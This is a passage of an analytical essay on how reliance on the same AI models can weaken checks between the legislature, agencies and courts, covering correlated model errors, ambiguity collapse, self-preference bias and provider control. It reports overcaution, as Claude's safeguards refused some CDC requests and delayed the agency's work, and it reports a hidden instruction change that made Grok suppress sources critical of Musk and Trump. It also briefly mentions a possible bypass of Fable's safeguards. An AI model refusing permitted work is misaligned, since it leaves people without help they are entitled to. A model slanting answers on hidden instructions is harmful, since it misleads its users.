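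A congressional office or a judge's chambers would usually be more exposed to the provider than the Pentagon was, because the Pentagon had special models on its own or its contractors' systems. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards, designed for the general public, that can detect a use Anthropic considers harmful and sometimes intervene in real time. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using that version, which refused some of the agency's requests and held up its work. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to fix the problem, and nothing in the court record suggests malice. A judge hearing a case about biological weapons, or a committee investigating one, could face similar refusals.

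On October 13 Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, the company argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending in November. For now the Pentagon may exclude Claude, but civilian agencies may buy it.

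### An order addressed to the provider

Anthropic released Fable, a version of Mythos with extra safeguards against hacking, to the public on June 9. Three days later the Commerce Department placed export controls on both models. Duncan (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration’s Anthropic restrictions* that this essentially forced them offline. Export controls are meant to keep technology from foreign militaries and spies, but these also cut off American users. The government offered no official explanation. Amazon had told the government that Amazon researchers might have found a way around Fable's safeguards, and Anthropic disputed how serious the finding was. The models returned on July 1.

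In February the president told agencies what not to use. In June the Commerce Department restricted what Anthropic could supply, which affected customers in every branch, whether or not their branch had approved the model.

Suppose the directive had covered the model inside a court's research tool. The clerk in the water case opens the tool on Friday and it doesn't work. The clerk can still read the several hundred pages, but a court that had arranged its staffing around the tool would soon fall behind. If the vendor switched to another model, the clerk might get a different summary on Monday without knowing why. A congressional committee might be using a tool to prepare to question the commerce secretary about the directive when the secretary's own department switches that tool off.

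There is no documented case of a court or congressional office suffering this way in June, and it would be surprising if there were many. Fable had been public for three days, and only selected partners had Mythos. The order did not cover Anthropic's older models, which were the only ones in the $1 offer to the other branches. It would have done far more harm if it had covered a model that staff had used daily for a year.

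On June 18, House Democrats Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu and House Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin wrote to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. They asked what risk the department had seen, what analysis it had done beforehand, and whether Anthropic's models differed from other companies'. They wanted answers by the end of the following week. In the passages that Duncan quotes, they worry about American competitiveness and about developers who cannot tell whether their own models might be next, but they don't mention Congress's access to AI for its own work. A letter from four members cannot compel a reply, though a committee with a subpoena could.

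### The International Criminal Court

Duncan also wrote that the directive had shaken trust abroad in American AI systems. The International Criminal Court in The Hague had already had a similar problem with email. In February 2025 Trump authorized sanctions on the court's officials, and his administration imposed them on its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. American companies generally may not provide services to a person under such sanctions. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

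Microsoft did not deny that Khan had lost access. It said it had been in contact with the court throughout and had never stopped or suspended services to the court as a whole. So the two accounts differ mainly over who was responsible for the disconnection and how much of the court it affected. In both accounts, a decision in Washington ended a prosecutor's use of an everyday tool at a court the United States does not belong to.

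The rest of the court kept using Microsoft's products, but it had no assurance that later sanctions would be limited to individuals. That autumn it confirmed that it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from Germany. A national parliament or court that relies on an American AI model is in a similar position, because its own government or the American government might act against the provider.

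### Whether courts could still check the executive

These events also support a more reassuring reading. Judicial review worked much as it would have in a dispute over a truck supplier. The executive tried to remove a provider from the whole government, and one district judge stopped it within four weeks. The executive won in the appeals court after a hearing, and the decision came with written reasons and a dissent. Agencies that lost Claude found other models.

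That is good evidence about courts that don't depend on the provider in question. Hardly any of the judges whom Jaitley and colleagues surveyed had knowingly used Claude. A court that used Claude for legal research would have been ruling on a ban that affected its own work. The government might have asked the judge to step aside, and a ruling for Anthropic would have looked self-interested even if it was legally sound. Replacing that judge with a colleague would not have helped if the whole court used Claude.

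A court may also rule too late to help. Lin's injunction came 27 days after the ban, which is fast for a federal court. The June directive lasted 19 days. An executive that wanted to deprive another branch of a tool for the last two weeks of a budget negotiation could do so before a judge ruled.

Judicial review also requires someone willing to sue. Anthropic brought both cases, at the risk of angering its largest potential customer, and Lin's rulings protect Anthropic's rights. Another provider might give in instead, and even Anthropic sometimes has. Before the June directive, US officials had become concerned about a South Korean telecommunications company that Anthropic had given access to Mythos, and they considered export controls. Duncan reports that Anthropic revoked the company's access and the administration held off. The company lost the model without a formal order that a court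 could have blocked.

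## Shared errors: why three reviews by similar models can miss the same fault

A model can also fail several branches while it is running normally. Suppose the staffer's water bill requires companies to warn their "customers". The legislator wanted the warning to reach every household, but tenants whose landlords pay for the water are not customers, so they would get no warning. The staffer asks the model to look for gaps in the draft, and its answer doesn't mention tenants. The official asks it to check the regulation, and it misses them again. When a tenants' group points out the omission in a court filing, the model leaves that point out of the clerk's summary.

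Three branches give a government three chances to notice a mistake. The second and third chances help much less if all the reviewers tend to overlook the same things.

### How a shared cause changes the arithmetic

Suppose each branch's review misses 10% of faults, and a miss in one branch doesn't change the chance of a miss in the others. All three reviews then miss one fault in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

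Now suppose half of each reviewer's misses have a cause that affects all three, such as a gap in the text the models learned from. That cause defeats every reviewer on 5% of faults. On the remaining faults each reviewer still misses about 5.3% independently, which keeps the individual miss rate at 10%. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gives the general formula for *n* reviewers:

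share of faults that all *n* miss = *s* + (1 − *s*) × *r*ⁿ

Here *s* is the share of faults that every reviewer misses because of the common cause, and *r* is each reviewer's miss rate on the rest. With *s* = 0.05, *r* = 0.053 and *n* = 3, the result is just over 0.05. About 50 faults in a thousand now get past all three reviews, about fifty times as many as before, although no single review has become less accurate. More reviewers would barely help, because they would also miss the faults counted in *s*.

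The one-half is an assumption. If the reviewers shared only a tenth of their misses, all three would miss about 1.1% of faults, which is still eleven times the independent rate. If they shared every miss, all three would miss 10%, and the second and third reviews would catch nothing the first had missed.

Researchers usually report shared error as a correlation between two models. It is 0 if knowing where one model errs doesn't help to predict where the other does, and 1 if they err on exactly the same cases. In the example, sharing half the misses gives a correlation of about 0.47. This can be compared with real measurements, but only roughly, because Chen proves that correlations between pairs cannot determine how often three or more models fail together. Three reviewers with the example's miss rates and correlations could jointly miss anything from 0.5% to 5.3% of faults, and the common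 cause in the example puts them near the top of that range.

Asking the models again may not help either. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, analyze simple classifiers that learn from one shared dataset. Retraining with fresh randomness can fix an error that comes from chance in the training procedure. But if the dataset contains no examples of a rare group, every classifier trained on it may fail that group, and only more data will help. Language models are far more complicated, but they could similarly all fail on a legal situation that hardly appears in any of their training text.

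### How often models err together

The largest comparison, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), covers more than 350 models. It examines pairs of models on the multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. In one dataset, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, both models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. In another, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

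Kim and colleagues found that when two models both answered a question wrong, more accurate models were more likely to give the same wrong answer. Coming from the same company raised this agreement by only 2 to 7 percentage points after adjusting for other features. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3, one of the closest pairs, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public statement connecting the two.

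Forecasts show a similar pattern. For *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions whose outcomes were already known. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites as typical for human forecasters. All three models put the chance of "yes" too high on average. The models' correlations probably overstate the problem, because an unpredictable outcome pushes everyone's error in the same direction. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any misconception.

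These models are now old. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested newer ones on a task closer to review, picking the better of two answers to a prompt. On 400 such pairs of answers, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right 91% to 93% of the time. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent reviewers would. With three of Google's Gemini models included, the average correlation was 0.42 for pairs of models from different companies and 0.40 for pairs within the Gemini family.

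That last comparison is between different models from one company. The staffer, the official and the clerk may all be using the same model, which would make their errors overlap more. In one of Chen's tests, the error correlation was 0.80 between repeated answers from a single model and 0.42 between different models of similar quality. If those correlations held for the branches' reviews, and came from a common cause as in the formula, all three reviews would miss about 8% of faults with one model and about 4.5% with three different ones. If their errors were independent, all three would miss only 0.1%.

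Larger panels don't solve this. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. A standard formula converts *n* correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

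effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × average correlation)

The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas nine independent models that agreed would be almost certain to be right.

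Lower error correlation doesn't always mean fewer joint errors, because joint errors also depend on how often each model is wrong. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models on true and false claims, reading each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families cut the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the verdicts, that share rose slightly. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) got better results by choosing models whose answers to unrelated prompts differed in structure, which reduced wrong majority answers by about a tenth. A government that only counts its providers therefore learns little about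 how independent their models are.

How often models fail together also depends on the format of the task. Chen gave a large set of models 79 graduate-level science questions. At least one model got each question right when it was multiple-choice, but every model got ten of them (12.7%) wrong when the answer options were removed. On open-ended mathematics, all 67 models in the pool failed on 5.2% of the problems. Drafting and summarizing are open-ended, so multiple-choice tests may understate how often models fail together in government work.

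*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that a panel of models almost never agreed unanimously on a wrong answer in competition mathematics, and did so on only 3% of graduate science questions. These results need not contradict Chen's, which count every case in which all the models were wrong, even if their answers differed. Someone who compares differing wrong answers will see that there is a problem, but the staffer, the official and the clerk don't compare answers, so all three reviews can overlook the tenants even if each does so in a different way.

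### How much of the agreement is excess

Some of this overlap would occur even between models that had nothing in common. Two students who have never met might take the same 100-question exam and both miss only the same ten questions, because those ten are too hard for either of them. Someone who knew only their scores would expect one shared miss (0.1 × 0.1 × 100) and would find the other nine suspicious.

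Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, make this objection to earlier measurements, including those in a paper by Kim and colleagues that Garg also worked on. They reanalyzed the same two collections of questions with a statistical model that allows some questions to be harder than others. The excess agreement shrank sharply and became slightly negative for some pairs of models.

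Jo and colleagues also demonstrate a problem with their own objection. Nobody knows in advance how hard a question is for a model, so the analysis infers difficulty from how many models get it wrong. If every model has the same blind spot, the questions in it are counted as hard. When they analyzed only OpenAI's models, they found hardly any excess agreement, and it emerged only as they added other companies' models. They also prove that a flexible enough baseline can make any set of answers look independent. They could not tell which explanation was right for the collection that covered fewer models. In the other collection, models clustered by developer, and they concluded that some of the excess agreement there was real.

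One way around the problem is to measure difficulty without using the models under test. Hossain and colleagues used the scores of small open-weight models, and the correlation between the leading models' errors stayed at about 0.47. Kohli used the amount of disagreement among the 100 people, which left at least two-thirds of the panel's shortfall unexplained. Neither method may detect some cases that are hard for leading models. But the three branches should worry about cases that people find easy and every leading model gets wrong.

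Whether the models missed the omission because it was hard to spot or because they had learned from the same text makes no difference to the tenants, but it matters for judging whether AI has weakened the branches' checks. If three human reviewers would also have missed it, the models have not made the checks any weaker. Testing this requires comparing models with people on the same cases, and there are few such comparisons. By Kohli's measure, human annotators had between four and six effective votes, about twice as many as the models. That suggests that using models does weaken the checks, although the same annotators had also defined the right answers, and labeling sentences is very different from reviewing a statute.

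### Tests on legal tasks

Exam and forecasting questions have known answers, so errors can be counted, but legal work often has no known answer. It also gives the model documents to work from, and the three branches ask for different things. A request to find gaps in a bill and a request to summarize filings could expose different weaknesses, which would make the errors less correlated than on an exam where every model gets the same question. Hossain and colleagues offer a little evidence against relying on this. In their main dataset, small models given the same style of instructions were no more correlated than those given different styles, though both styles asked for the same judgment.

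The closest legal equivalent to the exam studies is *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026), which tested 15 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, on questions that legal experts had checked. On the 305 multiple-choice questions, the models that failed chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Models of similar ability tended to give similar answers regardless of developer, and Claude Opus's answers were closer to Gemini's than to Claude Sonnet's.

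Yet there were only five questions that all 15 models got wrong, and at least one of the five depended on a document the models had not received. At least one model had the right answer to each of the others, but the vote often did not select it. On questions that required a written answer, no model scored above 0.45 out of 1 for correctness, and only about half of the legal provisions the models cited were correct. The models had to answer from memory, without the search tools of a product like CoCounsel. Even so, the 10% miss rate in the arithmetic above looks optimistic for this kind of work.

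Models do much better when given the source. For *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) built 3,396 short claims about decisions of New York's highest court, many of them deliberately false or unsupported. Seven models read the full text of each decision and judged whether it supported the claim. The best were right up to 97% of the time. This accuracy limits the harm from shared errors, because a fault gets past all three reviews only if the most accurate one misses it. But the models still accepted some unsupported claims, and they were worse at detecting missing support than contradictions, which matters for the tenants' case because it also involves something missing.

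Where the law is unclear, similar judgments can be a problem even if nobody has made an error. Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, had three examiners and 26 models grade the same 15 essay answers from a mock Thai bar exam. Everyone broadly agreed on ten answers. On the other five, the grading rules did not specify how to score a correct conclusion reached without citing the decisive provision. Two examiners gave such answers 6 to 8 points out of 10, and the third gave 1 or 2. Twenty-two of the models graded in or near the majority's range, and none consistently graded like the third examiner.

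Five answers and one strict examiner are a tiny sample. But courts can use readings like the third examiner's, as when Judge Henderson dissented in the Anthropic case. If a clerk in every chambers asks a model what "prompt" means, a defensible minority reading may never reach a judge who would have adopted it.

*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) compared how three models and three people rated the comprehensiveness of AI-written legal reasoning about cases from the European Court of Human Rights. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models agreed with each other at 0.41 and the people at only 0.09. Each model's ratings tracked the human consensus weakly, so the models' agreement was poor evidence that they were right.

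None of these tests follows one fault from a bill through a regulation to a court, or accounts for the limits on what each branch can review and correct. The simple arithmetic is too optimistic because it assumes that every branch looks for the fault and can correct it. An agency generally has to work with the statute as the legislature wrote it, and a court generally rules on the points the parties raise. The staffer's review may therefore be the only one where "customers" can be freely changed to "households".

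### What human reviewers change

The arithmetic so far treats the model's review as each branch's only review, but a person can catch faults the model missed. If the person in each branch independently catches half of those, about 0.6% of all faults get past all three branches, instead of 5%. If the people trust the model and catch only one in ten, about 3.7% do.

One careful reviewer can make up for much inattention elsewhere. A clerk who reads every filing and catches 90% of the faults that all three models missed would bring the total down to 0.5%, even if nobody else checked anything. That is slightly better than the result from three people who each catch half.

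These calculations assume that people don't repeat the model's mistakes. Someone who reads the model's answer first may check only the issues it raises. Some evidence suggests that experienced people resist this. Spiro examined 179 forecasting questions that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT and, after accounting for everyone's movement toward the truth, detected no shift in human forecasts toward the models' answers. But the forecasters were unusually skilled, and the study had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated.

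Courts also get help from outsiders with a reason to look for faults. The water company's lawyers will search the regulation for any weakness that helps their client, and the tenants' group has already found the omission on its own. For now, humans also do most of the judging, since federal judges use AI mainly to find and read material. But the tenants' point disappeared at that stage, and the clerk would find it by opening the group's filing.

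## One model drafting a rule, applying it and helping to interpret it

Leaving out the tenants was a mistake that anyone who noticed it could have pointed out. The word "prompt" in the water bill is a different problem, because it has several defensible meanings and somebody has to choose one. It could mean within a short fixed time, or it could mean without avoidable delay, which would give a company longer when a laboratory is slow to confirm a test. Someone who prefers a fixed time still has to choose between, for example, 24 hours and 72.

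In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) use "ambiguity collapse" to describe cases where a language model gives a word like this a single meaning, bypassing the debate through which people would normally settle it. They accept that a model often has to pick one meaning to be useful, but they worry about cases where the word's openness was serving a purpose. Their argument is conceptual, and the chain of events that follows is hypothetical.

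### One reading that appears three times

Suppose some legislators want a warning within a day and others fear false alarms. Both groups can vote for "prompt" because it sets no deadline. The staffer then asks the model for a plain summary of the bill for the committee's report. According to the summary, companies must normally warn households within 24 hours. No legislator proposed that number, but the staffer leaves it in because it sounds sensible.

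The agency official asks the model to define "prompt" and also gets 24 hours. A careful official would check this against the committee's report and find that it matches. The official would then have good reason to think the legislature meant 24 hours.

When the water company sues, the judge asks the model what "prompt" ordinarily means in a warning about unsafe water. The answer is that the word means without delay, usually within a day. The judge now has a committee report, a regulation from a specialist agency and apparent evidence of how the public uses the word, which all agree but came from the same model.

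The difference this makes to the judge's confidence is easy to calculate. Suppose there are only two possible readings, the judge starts out undecided, and each source picks the better reading four times in five. If three independent sources agree, the probability that they are right is

0.8³ / (0.8³ + 0.2³) ≈ 0.98

If the second and third sources only repeat the first, the probability is still 80%. A judge who doesn't know this and treats the three as independent would be 98% confident when the evidence justifies only 80%.

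A person could question the 24-hour figure at any stage. The staffer could ask the legislators whether they meant 24 hours. That might restart the argument that the word "prompt" had settled, but elected members would then make the choice. The official could ask water companies how long it takes to confirm a test, and write down why 24 hours is better than 72. The number would then have its own justification, even if a model had suggested it first. The judge could ask the government's lawyer where the committee got its number, but if the staffer kept no record, the lawyer may not know.

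One of these steps, using a model to apply a rule, has already happened. In 2023 an Iowa school district had to comply with a law against library books that depict "sex acts". Gur-Arieh and colleagues recount that the district used ChatGPT to screen its whole catalogue instead of having people review each book. They point out that the Bible is a borderline case under such a rule, and that whoever has to decide can't see this from a model's yes or no.

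### Asking a model for ordinary meaning

American judges often interpret a statute or contract by its ordinary meaning, which is how an ordinary speaker would understand it. Judge Kevin Newsom suggested using language models for this in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.* (2024), a case before the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. James Snell had installed an in-ground trampoline, and his insurance covered "landscaping". Newsom spent hours on dictionaries and photographs but couldn't explain why the job did or didn't count as landscaping.

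He then had a clerk ask ChatGPT, which defined landscaping as altering the visible features of land "for aesthetic or practical purposes" and, when asked directly, answered that installing a trampoline could qualify. Google's Bard answered that it depended on the definition. Neither answer affected the outcome, because the court ruled against Snell for having stated in his insurance application that he did no such work.

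Newsom made his proposal in a concurrence, a separate opinion by a judge who agrees with the result. He asked his colleagues only to consider using models alongside dictionaries and the usual rules of interpretation. His main reason was that models learn from an enormous amount of everyday writing. They are also far cheaper than a survey of the public, and a judge can publish the question and the model's answer, whereas judges seldom explain why they preferred one dictionary definition to another. He advised judges to ask models what a word generally means, not how it applies to the facts of a case, and to try several wordings and models.

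Newsom followed some of this advice in *United States v. Deleon*, which the Eleventh Circuit (2024) decided that September. A robber had pointed a gun at a cashier, and his sentence depended on whether he had "physically restrained" the cashier. Newsom asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini ten times each what the phrase ordinarily means. The wording varied, but he found a common core of restraint through bodily contact or some device in all 30 answers, and he called the agreement reassuring.

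This agreement is less reassuring than it would be among 30 independent answers, because ten answers from one model come from the same parameters, and different companies' models tend to make the same mistakes. What the answers had in common also came partly from Newsom's own summary. One of Claude's answers listed blocking someone's path, which requires neither contact nor a device.

Human judges were much more divided. Judge Rosenbaum, who wrote another concurrence in the case, counted at least five other federal appeals courts that require more than a pointed gun, and four that share the Eleventh Circuit's broader view. Someone reading only the models' answers would not have learned that courts seriously disagreed about the phrase. But Newsom had asked the models for a definition, not whether pointing a gun was enough.

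The judges applied the broader view anyway and upheld the longer sentence, because the court's earlier decisions bound them. Newsom agreed that they had to, although he thought those decisions were wrong. Precedent kept the models' reading from affecting the outcome in this case.

Asking several models is more useful when they disagree. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a test in which different models applied the broadly worded principles Anthropic uses in training to the same scenarios and often reached different verdicts. They take such disagreement as a sign that a principle has several reasonable readings. If a judge asked three models what "prompt" means and got 24 hours, 72 hours and "as soon as practicable", the judge would at least know that the word left a choice to make.

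### How closely models match people's readings

Some evidence supports Newsom. A 2020 survey asked 2,835 people about the meaning of "vehicle". *The Ordinary Meaning Bot* (Kruse, 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to simulate all 2,835 respondents, with realistic demographic profiles, and found no statistically significant difference between the simulated answers and the real ones. However, the study tested only one word, and GPT-4o might have learned about the survey in training. *An AI Playground for the Courts* (Ho and Martin, 2026) describes another experiment, in which models predicted the consensus meaning of words from real cases about as well as judges did.

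Models do worse when researchers vary the wording of a question. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) used 138 hypothetical insurance disputes, such as whether a GPS unit in a car counts as an "accessory". About 30 people had already judged each one. The study put every dispute to 15 models in nine wordings. One wording changed "yes or no" to "no or yes", and another asked whether the customer was *not* covered. In 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute, the model reached opposite conclusions under different wordings.

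That figure makes the best models look worse than they were. Some of the wordings contained double negatives that would confuse people too, and several of the models were small or had not been trained to follow instructions. GPT-4 reached the same conclusion with at least seven of the nine wordings in 125 of the 138 disputes.

But GPT-4 was a mediocre guide to what people thought. With the best wording, it matched the majority view 83% of the time, while always answering "covered" would have matched it 61% of the time. Even the 83% depended on a cut-off that the researchers set when they already had the human answers. In one dispute, an artist fills an upstairs bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint damages the walls. The policy covers a sudden flow of water from an "internal source". GPT-4's answer strongly favored coverage, but only 17% of people thought the damage was covered.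 All the models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

The model's sensitivity to wording could either break the chain in the water example or strengthen it. If the official and the judge phrase their questions differently, they may get different answers and realize that the word is open to interpretation. But someone who wants a particular answer can keep rewording the question until the model gives it, a practice Purushothama and colleagues call "prompt shopping".

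A clerk could accidentally do something similar by pasting in the regulation and asking whether 24 hours is a fair reading of "prompt". The way a question is put can shape the answer. When Ho and Martin tested a model on questions from a real appeal, one question misdescribed a precedent, and the model accepted the false description and reasoned from it.

The clerk's question would bring the agency's view into a reading that is supposed to be the court's own. As Rosenbaum noted in *Deleon*, the Supreme Court held in 2024 that courts may not defer to an agency's interpretation merely because a statute is ambiguous, unless Congress gave the agency discretion to interpret it. A judge could obey that rule and still adopt the agency's reading, mistaking it for the public's.

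Using another company's model would not necessarily prevent this. Because the regulation is public, a model trained later may have learned from it that prompt notice means 24 hours, and a model that can search the web may find the regulation online. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call this kind of effect interpretive lock-in, in which an early choice of meaning becomes the default because people and programs keep reusing it.

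The problem here can arise without anyone tampering with training data, which Newsom thought a litigant would struggle to do after the fact because training stops at a cutoff date. He also noted that courts want the meaning a word had when the legislature adopted it. A model trained before the bill passed would be free of the regulation's influence, but it might be the same model that suggested 24 hours to the staffer.

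### Who gains influence over the meaning

Ho and Martin also report a concern that AI companies' undisclosed training choices can affect how a model uses words. Their example is ChatGPT's overuse of "delve", which they trace to data workers in Nigeria and Kenya, who use the word more often than Americans do. Readers noticed "delve" because it kept turning up, but they would be less likely to notice a slight tilt toward strict deadlines.

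Ho and Martin warn that if judges treat a model as a neutral measure of ordinary meaning, some influence over the law could quietly pass to its developer, even if no one deliberately steers the model. They recommend that courts test different wordings, model families and versions, and compare the answers with those of people.

Pruss and Allen, of the University of Illinois Chicago and the University of Pittsburgh School of Law, direct their criticism at the judge. They dispute that models will make interpretation more objective, because a judge who uses a model to infer ordinary meaning still has to make discretionary choices. Newsom, for example, asked two questions about the trampoline and later decided that only the first was the right kind to ask.

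Both criticisms can be correct. The developer influences which answers are likely, and the judge chooses the question and decides how much weight to give the answer. But only the judge has to give reasons that a higher court can review. If the judge's reason for adopting a meaning is that the model gave it, the higher court has little to examine, because nobody can explain in court why training produced that answer.

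### Whether models favor their own text

Staff may also ask a model to compare texts. The official might ask whether the model's draft definition is better than one from the water company's lawyers, and the clerk might ask which side argues more persuasively. If models rated model-written text more highly, the regulation would start with an advantage unrelated to its merits.

In 2025, Laurito and colleagues tested whether language models prefer text written by language models, using 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Each item had a description from a person and one from each of five models. The same five models then chose between the human description and a model's. Żatuchin reanalyzed the results in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026). All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones between 77% and 95% of the time, while people chose GPT-4's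 only 36% of the time.

This could be a taste for model-written text in general, or each model could have an extra preference for its own. Żatuchin separated the two by putting the results in a grid, with a row for each model as writer and a column for each model as chooser. On the diagonal, each model judges its own text. Every model appears there once as writer and once as chooser, so differences in how well models write, or in how much they like model-written text, cancel out:

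own-model preference = average of the 5 diagonal cells − average of the other 20 cells

For products, the averages were 78.8% and 77.5%, a preference of 1.3 percentage points. The preference was −1.0 points for papers and 5.4 for films. Across all 21,828 valid trials it was 1.9 points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6, so there may be no own-model preference. The experiment would almost certainly have detected a preference of five points, but it could have missed one of two or three. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands and acknowledges that the question is relevant to its business, but the data are public.

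Żatuchin found a much larger effect in an experiment that Tan and colleagues published in 2024. Four models answered questions using two passages, one from a search and one that a model had written. The own-model preference was 14.8 points, although with only four models the interval runs from 0.1 to 29.6. A model's own passage repeated what the model already took to be true, so the models may have favored the answer rather than the writing. Laurito and colleagues avoided this problem by having the human and the models describe each item from the same facts.

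Tan's experiment is closer to the water case. The draft regulation contains the model's reading of "prompt". If the clerk asks the same model whether the agency or the company has the better reading, it may choose the agency's because it would have given that reading itself, even if it doesn't recognize the text or rate its style more highly.

Other researchers have argued that many reports of self-preference measured something else, such as differences in quality. A model that writes better answers than its rival should prefer them. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore compared each model's verdicts with the combined verdict of three outside models. Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answers to those of Llama 3.1 70B 52.3% of the time, while Llama split the wins evenly. The outside models preferred Qwen's answers even more often, 54.5% of the time, so Qwen's preference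 may reflect better answers rather than bias.

By this measure, a very small version of Qwen overrated its own answers by 41.7 points and a medium-sized one by only 2.1. Rewriting both sides' answers in the same style also reduced the bias. But the method can't detect a preference that all models share, because the outside judges would have it too and their scores would treat it as quality. Chen and colleagues compared the outside judges' choices with people's on 100 pairs of answers, and the choices matched on 74.

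Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that a model which gets a question wrong is often a poor judge of other answers to it, so it may pick its own wrong answer more or less at random. To measure this, they replaced the judge's own inferior answer with an equally inferior one from another model. In one dataset, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own inferior answers a 39% chance of winning, only about seven points more than it gave the replacements. When they applied this check to four earlier studies, only about half of the self-preference results remained statistically significant.

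Some models therefore still prefer their own answers after allowing for this criticism, but the preference varies widely. Żatuchin cites a 2026 test of 20 models on answers of equal quality, in which eight favored their own answers and nine favored the competing ones. Several other studies in the same survey found that models favor text from related models by roughly 3 to 12 points.

If the clerk's model favors the regulation because the same model wrote it, the court can switch to another provider. But if models in general favor model-written text, switching would not help, and a person would have to make the comparison. The evidence for this general preference is stronger, but none of these experiments used statutes, regulations or judgments. Legal drafting follows strict conventions, so human and model-written versions of a legal text may be more alike than human and model-written descriptions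 of a film.

A shared taste would not affect all the parties equally. If the water company's lawyers write their filings with a model, the regulation has no advantage over those filings. The tenants' group would then be the only party at a disadvantage if it writes its filings without a model.

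## What a provider could see and change across the branches

In the water example, the provider only trained and sold a model, and the 24-hour reading of "prompt" reached all three branches without anyone at the company intending it. But a provider can also act deliberately. It writes the model's rules, decides what the model refuses, replaces old versions and usually receives the text customers send, and it can serve customers differently. Companies openly do some of these things, and researchers have measured others. The most worrying uses are still hypothetical, with no known case involving a legislature or court.

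### Training and standing instructions

A provider that wanted its model to favor fixed deadlines could train it on examples that favor them. The employees who prepared the examples would know, and outsiders could look for the tendency by asking the model many versions of the same question.

Some companies publish the rules they train their models to follow. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by their source. Root rules, which nobody can override, come first, followed by OpenAI's other system-level rules, the instructions of the company that built the product, and finally the user's. If the vendor of a court's research tool tells the model to present both sides and the clerk asks for only one, the vendor's instruction takes precedence, though OpenAI's own rules would override both.

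Publishing the rules lets legislators and judges object to them, but it doesn't guarantee that the model follows them. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI conceded that its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec, and released tests to measure the gap.

OpenAI can also steer a model by adding an instruction, called a system message, to the conversation. Companies that build products on the model may not know the message exists. OpenAI has promised never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. That promise doesn't cover a judge who uses the same model through another company's research tool.

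Standing instructions have already distorted political answers in at least one product. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) reports that the head of engineering at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, admitted that someone had changed the instructions of its model Grok. The change made Grok refuse queries that surfaced sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.

Federal agencies have some right to ask about such instructions. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a White House budget office memo, requires them to request a model's usage policy and a summary of its training, risks and test results. They may also ask about system-level instructions, content filters and tests for bias. An agency that buys through a reseller may learn less, because the answers depend on whether the developer is willing to cooperate.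 The memo binds only the executive branch, so Congress and the courts have to negotiate their own right to ask. It also excludes national security systems and lapses in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

The same memo gives one branch a way to change a model the others use. It carries out President Trump's order that models bought by agencies be truthful and ideologically neutral, and it tells agencies to write contracts they can end if a vendor refuses to correct violations. A provider might respond by retraining the one model it sells to everybody. Congress and the courts would then get a model adjusted to the executive's idea of neutrality. It is not known whether any provider has done this.

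### Refusals and filters

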